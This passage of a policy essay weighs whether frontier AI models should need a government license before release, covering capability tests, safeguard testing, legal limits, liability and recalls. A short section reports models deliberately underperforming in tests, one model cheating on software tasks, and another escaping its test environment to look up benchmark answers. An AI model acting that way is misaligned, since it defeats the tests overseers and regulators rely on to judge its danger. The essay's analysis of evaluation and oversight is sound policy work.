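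Even a perfect measurement wouldn't settle whether Moonshot should have released K3.1 Pro. The model is much better at hacking than K3, so Moonshot's users gained a lot of dangerous ability. But Moonshot reported that a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek had scored 85.7%, so the release may have added little to what attackers could already download.

### Models that behave differently in tests

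Some models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested, and researchers have seen models deliberately underperform in experiments. It's unclear how often this affects the tests companies use to make release decisions. For a licensing law, deliberate underperformance is more worrying than ordinary measurement error, because a longer test or a larger sample wouldn't necessarily reveal it.

Models can also cheat to get a higher score. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. METR was reassured that OpenAI seemed able to detect such behavior, but warned that future models might hide it better. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. A regulator should discard the resulting score but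 treat the escape as evidence of a dangerous ability.

The best protection is not to rely on a single score. Testers can read the full test records and compare the results with what the model does for ordinary users. If a model scores 20% on hacking tasks but regularly finds serious flaws in customers' software, the regulator shouldn't accept that score. A law could treat unexplained low scores as inconclusive and require more evidence before approval. This would sometimes delay a harmless model, so the regulator should have to explain what looks wrong.

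### What a license has to measure besides ability

The danger of a release depends on the model's safeguards as well as its abilities. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, according to The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs*. A test of the underlying model would give the same result for both, but releasing Mythos 5.1 to everyone would be riskier than releasing Fable 5.1.

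Testing only the public version of a model can understate its capabilities. A model that refuses every hacking request would score zero, even if it could carry out a serious attack once someone bypassed its safeguards. A regulator should therefore test the model's capabilities with the safeguards off and test the safeguards separately. The other measurements it needs depend on how the model is released.

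| Release | What to measure besides ability without safeguards | When to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Public access on the developer's servers | How hard the safeguards are to bypass, and how quickly the developer notices and responds | After a serious bypass, a change to the filters or a major improvement in tools |
| Selected customers only | How well the developer vets customers and monitors their use | When the developer admits new kinds of customers |
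| Published weights | Ability after retraining and with the best available tools | Before release, since nobody can recall the copies |
| Use inside the company | Security of the weights, and which systems the model can reach | When the model gets new tools or permissions |

For a hosted model, the regulator needs to measure how strong the safeguards are. It could give a team of specialists 200 hours to find a way around the filters that works for many different requests. A single success, like the reported bypass behind the June 2026 shutdown, shouldn't automatically rule out a license, so the regulator should publish in advance how serious a bypass must be to do so.

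As under the Romney group's 2024 framework, a regulator could license a model for hosted use but not for open release, where users can remove its safeguards. Moonshot has recently left a gap between the two steps. It made K3 available on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, and it left 12 days for K3.1 Pro. A regulator could require a gap like this and use it to test the model and decide on open release, though it might need more than 12 days.

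### Who runs the tests and who can see them

Developers can test their own models most easily, but they benefit from a low score when a high one would delay a release. Government institutes don't have this incentive, and they can test competing models in the same way. For example, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The result was reassuring in one respect, since K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, according to TechInformed, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

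The test used 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest comparison models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The institutes tested the closed American models with their safeguards off, which was the right way to compare abilities. They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

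The institutes could run only some of their tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability relied on ExploitBench alone, which made it less certain. A licensing law could solve this by requiring developers to provide suitable access before the review period begins. Otherwise, a developer could benefit from making its model hard to test.

The regulator also has to decide whether to publish the tasks. Published tasks can end up in training data, and models may then score well by remembering the answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites surveys warning that scores can overstate how well a model handles new problems unless testers protect or update the tasks.

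Private tests avoid some of this, but they don't stay useful forever. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence, but the finding is plausible because a better model will solve more tasks whether or not it has seen them before.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many tasks in a public coding benchmark had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A similar mistake in a secret hacking test could make a dangerous model look safe for years. Even public benchmarks often lack the details a reviewer needs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI looked at eight benchmarks, verified one and found three flawed. The other four did not provide enough information for a verdict.

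A sensible compromise is to publish the method, the scoring rules and some sample tasks, but keep the current tasks secret. The regulator could replace the tasks regularly and publish the old ones so that researchers can look for errors. It would have to withhold any old tasks that would help attackers, such as those based on flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

A company that is refused a license because of a secret capability test needs a way to challenge the result without seeing the tasks. The law could let an independent expert examine the tasks and the model's answers in confidence, then tell the company and the court whether the scoring was sound. This would add time and cost to each appeal, but without it the company would have to take the result on trust.

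## The case for and against requiring a license

Even with a fair and accurate test, policymakers would have to decide whether a model that reaches a dangerous level should stay off the market until an official approves it. Requiring a license delays every covered model, including harmless ones, so supporters have to explain why the government shouldn't simply act when something goes wrong.

### Why release might have to wait

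Some harm is irreversible. Nobody can recall published weights or undo a pandemic. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that governments tend to regulate after a disaster. For example, the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. They argue that regulating AI only after an equivalent accident may be too late.

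Developers also have too little reason to be careful. A company collects the revenue from an early release but bears only part of the damage, since most victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic would be neither its customers nor its shareholders. If it delays out of caution, it may lose its lead to a less careful competitor.

Finally, a regulator has the most leverage before release. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, study the approval system of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires companies to test their drugs and can reject a drug based on the results. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the FDA is harder to convince than their own managers. They also try to stay on good terms with the FDA because they will need its approval for their next drug. But once a drug is on sale, they have less reason to keep testing it. Five years after the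 FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

Whether a licensing review is worth the delay depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose a three-month review of each model costs the public $2 billion in lost benefits, and these reviews catch half of the models that would otherwise cause a $1 trillion disaster. The reviews pay for themselves if more than 0.4% of the models they cover are that dangerous, because 0.004 × 0.5 × $1 trillion = $2 billion. If the true figure is 0.01%, the delay costs 40 times as much as it saves. Nobody knows the true figure, and people who disagree about licensing often disagree mainly about what it is.

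Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, suspect that it is low. They recall the 2010 panic over synthetic biology, when people wrongly feared that amateurs would soon build pathogens at home. They also found pointers on pandemic pathogens in Wikipedia similar to those that chatbots had given students in a 2023 exercise. If laboratories and suppliers of materials are the bottleneck, regulating them may do more good than licensing models. That point is still reasonable, but novices' large gains in the more recent computer-based biology trial suggest that the Wikipedia comparison is out of date.

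### Competition and capture

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an early case against licensing in June 2023, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argued that under licensing only a handful of companies would be able to build the best models, and that this concentration would create its own dangers. A flaw in one model would expose thousands of apps, and every employer using that model might reject the same applicant because it rated them poorly. They also saw the companies' lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

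Guha and colleagues support this with evidence from older licensing systems. One study put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. Another linked lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state would require licenses in health care. Some studies, however, found that licensing improved the quality of health services.

The drug figure probably overstates what an AI license would cost. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the main expense of drug approval is the experiments rather than the agency's decision, and a computer can run most hacking tests without patients. Biological trials with hundreds of participants would be much harder for a small company to afford. The government could pay for those trials, or require them only of models that do well on cheaper tests.

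The companies' own behavior is weak evidence of capture. If licenses greatly favored the largest developers, OpenAI would presumably still want them, but by 2025 Altman was calling government approval before release "disastrous". Anthropic has moved the other way, and Axios expected critics to accuse it of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. A company can believe AI is dangerous and also profit from rules meant to reduce the danger, so a rule's effect on competitors matters more than the company's motives for supporting it.

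Political control is a newer concern. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter that the president can fire the heads of regulatory agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quotes Ben Rossen's warning that Congress could not protect the leaders of an AI licensing commission from removal. A president could therefore press the commission to refuse a license to a company he dislikes.

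Fixed criteria, deadlines and appeals would make political favoritism in licensing harder. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" days before the government restricted his company's models. Dean Ball, who co-wrote a proposal to regulate large developers, would have the government decide how safe a model must be and private technical bodies determine how to measure it. This would protect the measurements from favoritism better than the final decision, which political appointees would still make.

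### Weights published abroad

Licensing leaves a gap when a foreign company publishes a model's weights. Moonshot needed no American license to release Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people downloaded in November 2026. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin argues that a country can regulate how people use AI but can't by itself limit which capabilities exist, because the research is public and computing power is for sale.

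Falling training costs make this worse. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of image recognition, where the cost of training a classifier of a given quality fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. They concluded that licensing would provide a delay of a few years at most.

An American license could still bind companies that host a foreign model in the United States or build it into products there, but it could not stop people from running the model on their own computers. Criminals are the people most likely to do so.

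A delay of a few years, or even six months, may still be valuable. Mowshowitz argues that defenders need a better model than attackers have, at least at first, because attackers with an equally good one can do a lot of damage before the defenders finish patching. A license could provide this head start as long as the best closed models are ahead of the open ones. The head start would help less against biological weapons, since vaccines take much longer to make and distribute than software patches.

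Other countries might also adopt similar rules. European drug regulation used to be looser than American, but Carpenter and Ezell report that it moved toward the American approach and that many observers now consider it the stricter of the two. Drug regulators had an easier task, however, because each country could protect its own patients by controlling what its pharmacies sold, while an AI model released in one country can harm people everywhere.

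Critics sometimes argue both that governments can't enforce a license requirement and that it would entrench a few companies. In the worst case, both are true, because honest startups obey the rule while criminals and foreign developers ignore it. The objections would conflict if everyone ignored the rule, since it would then exclude nobody.

### Whether the government could run it

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, is the obvious American body to test models for a license. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal year 2026, less than 1% of the median cost of developing one drug. The EU AI Office had only 40 people working on AI safety, while US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell.

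CAISI has also had an unstable year. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as its director, then replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished onboarding, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Ball wrote that CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of the June dispute over Anthropic's models. Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials that month about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. CAISI had resumed work by the time it tested Kimi K3 with its British counterpart.

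Funding a licensing agency would be easier than staffing it. Drug companies have paid fees toward FDA reviews since 1992, and AI developers could do the same for license reviews. But the people who can judge a frontier model can earn far more by building one. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* estimates that establishing a dedicated agency and its standards would take months, if not years. Amodei already considers the first policy steps at least a year behind the technology. A licensing law that took effect before the agency was ready would mostly leave developers waiting for licenses.

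### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors

Supporters of licensing often point to industries where companies already need approval.

| Regulator | What it examines | How long approval takes | A known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Safety and effectiveness, first in animals and then in human trials | Median of 2.8 years in 1986–1992; 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018 | Companies leave many promised follow-up studies unfinished |
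| FAA | An aircraft's design, then the manufacturer's ability to build copies | About five years for the Boeing 737 MAX | Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Reactor design and protection against accidents, before construction and operation | Almost four years for two reactors at Vogtle, Georgia | A licensed reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 |

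A slow FDA review keeps a good drug from patients who need it, but a fast one can lead to approval of a bad drug. Guha and colleagues cite research suggesting that the FDA sped up partly by relying on less evidence. A license requirement also doesn't help much if the agency lets applicants check their own products. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had delegated safety evaluations to Boeing's own engineers. Shreves, in *AI Alignment Is a Governance Problem*, compares this to AI companies evaluating their own models.

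Even the faster drug reviews are slow compared with AI development. A standard 10.1-month review that began when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 would have ended in February 2027, after the company had released several successors.

Carpenter and Ezell find deeper problems with the comparison to drug approval. A drug is a particular molecule, so data from thousands of patients can be combined. But a model keeps changing, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Drug regulators also know many of the side effects to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. They liken adversarial testing of AI to the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

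AI development is also easier to hide than drug development. Drug trials involve hospitals and outside scientists, but an AI developer can train and test a model on its own servers, where only the company that supplies the computing power might notice. An unapproved model is worth stealing even before its release, whereas an unapproved drug can be stored safely. An AI license might therefore have to cover training and security as well as release.

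The FDA, which had authorized 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, is experimenting with plans that let a manufacturer make specified changes without applying again. This partly solves the problem of constant updates. A frontier developer could similarly get advance permission for small updates, though it is harder to predict how an update will affect a general-purpose model than a program that reads X-rays.

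Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for drug-style approval may not exist yet but could develop. Drug law began with weaker powers. From 1906, the government could inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but it couldn't review them before sale until the 1930s. It began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. This history favors starting with reports and recalls, unless the first serious AI accident is one that society can't recover from, which Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge is possible.

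### Whether a license restricts speech

In the United States, a developer could challenge a licensing requirement under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A rule that requires official permission to speak is a "prior restraint", which courts treat with particular suspicion. Mark and Scher examine whether an AI licensing requirement would be one.

Free-speech protection may differ for different parts of a model. In a 1990s case about an encryption program, a court treated the source code as speech because researchers used it to communicate ideas. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, because people don't communicate ideas by discussing individual parameters. They expect courts to protect a chatbot's text as the speech of the person using it.

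Even so, they think a license could survive a court challenge. Courts have accepted permit systems for speech that offer clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and that require the government to justify each refusal. A license normally makes the applicant prove that its model is safe, so this last requirement would reverse the burden of proof. The agency could then lose in court whenever a model's test score was borderline.

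These safeguards are unnecessary if the rule is content-neutral, meaning it doesn't depend on what the speech is about. A rule about how well a developer secures its weights would probably qualify. A test of whether a model explains how to make a bioweapon might not, and the government would then have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could show this. In 2010, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. Courts have also upheld restrictions on software that helps people make untraceable guns.

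The events of June 2026 made this a practical question, but as HSF Kramer points out, Anthropic cooperated with the government instead of suing, so its case produced no ruling. Ball called for test cases to establish that creating and using frontier AI is protected expression. The lawyer Preston Byrne argued that a chatbot's user is both speaker and listener, so controlling use means regulating speech. Mowshowitz doubts that courts would extend protection that far, and warns that if they did, the government would try to stop companies from training such models.

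### What Congress has to spell out

An agency also needs legal authority to issue licenses. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that licensing AI would count as a major question, and they found no existing agency with general power to restrict frontier models.

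Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis for the export controls on Anthropic is at least plausible, but wants Congress to set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Days before the shutdown, Heath (2026) raised a similar concern in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objecting that Trump's executive order relied on broad discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

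Ordinary rulemaking is slow, however. The White House can take 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 for a complicated rule, and a final White House review can take another 90. That adds up to seven months to a year, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. An agency that followed this process every time it updated a test would always be behind the technology.

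Congress can shorten the process or waive parts of it. It could define the harms and the burden of proof in the statute and let the agency update the tests quickly. The agency would still need to explain its choices, because courts strike down rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". A threshold based on published evidence would be much easier to defend than one based on an official's general impression of a model.

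### Liability, audits and recalls

One alternative to licensing is to let companies release what they like and hold them liable for the harm it causes. Liability needs no licensing agency or threshold, and it covers harms that lawmakers did not foresee. It works best for ordinary accidents, where the victim can show what happened and the company can afford the damages.

Liability works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most what it is worth, so its expected loss is only $50 million. On purely financial grounds, it would spend at most $50 million to remove the danger, even though removing it would be worth $1 billion to society. Victims might also struggle to prove which model an attacker used, or that the attack would have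 failed without it.

Compulsory insurance would help because AI companies would pay for risk in advance and insurers would have a reason to inspect them. But insurers normally set prices from past losses, and there are few comparable losses from AI. Insurers also cap their payouts. Lawmakers could require both insurance and a license, as the US does for nuclear operators.

Outside auditors can be faster and better paid than civil servants. The Stanford researchers favor government-supervised audits and mandatory reporting of harmful incidents over a powerful new AI regulator. Ball also wants private auditors supervised by the government. But auditors depend on the companies for their income, and a critical report changes nothing unless someone is required to act on it. If the law forbids release without an auditor's approval, the audit becomes a license issued by a private body.

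A recall power lets harmless models go on sale without delay and lets the government act on evidence from real use instead of predictions. But a recall can be very disruptive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June shutdown the worst version of a licensing regime, because it came after release and had no agreed threshold. Better rules could set a threshold, but customers would still lose a product they had come to rely on. A recall is a reasonable substitute for a license when a developer hosts the model on its own servers. It is close to useless for published weights, so open release of a highly dangerous model is the best candidate for a license.

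### Who wants what

Few people in office support outright licensing. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar support it in their bill to ban superintelligence. Outside government, the Future of Life Institute has supported licenses for advanced systems, and Mark and Scher call approval before release a sound policy. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

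The power to block has more support, including from the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the outline of the SAFE AI Act. Anthropic is its most prominent corporate supporter. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants models to pass inspections before release, as aircraft do, which sounds close to a license. But Anthropic also warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". According to Transformer, licensing may be necessary, but it should require formal tests and a proper statute.

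Ball and the Stanford researchers trust auditors more, and OpenAI's recent proposals also focus on audits and reporting. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues that a license alone would not be enough, especially if it covered only the most capable models.

David Sacks and Adam Thierer, both on the right, oppose licensing as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but don't share all of their reasons. Thierer has long argued that self-regulation and the courts can deal with most harm from AI. The Trump administration also officially rejects licensing, although it briefly imposed licensing on Anthropic.
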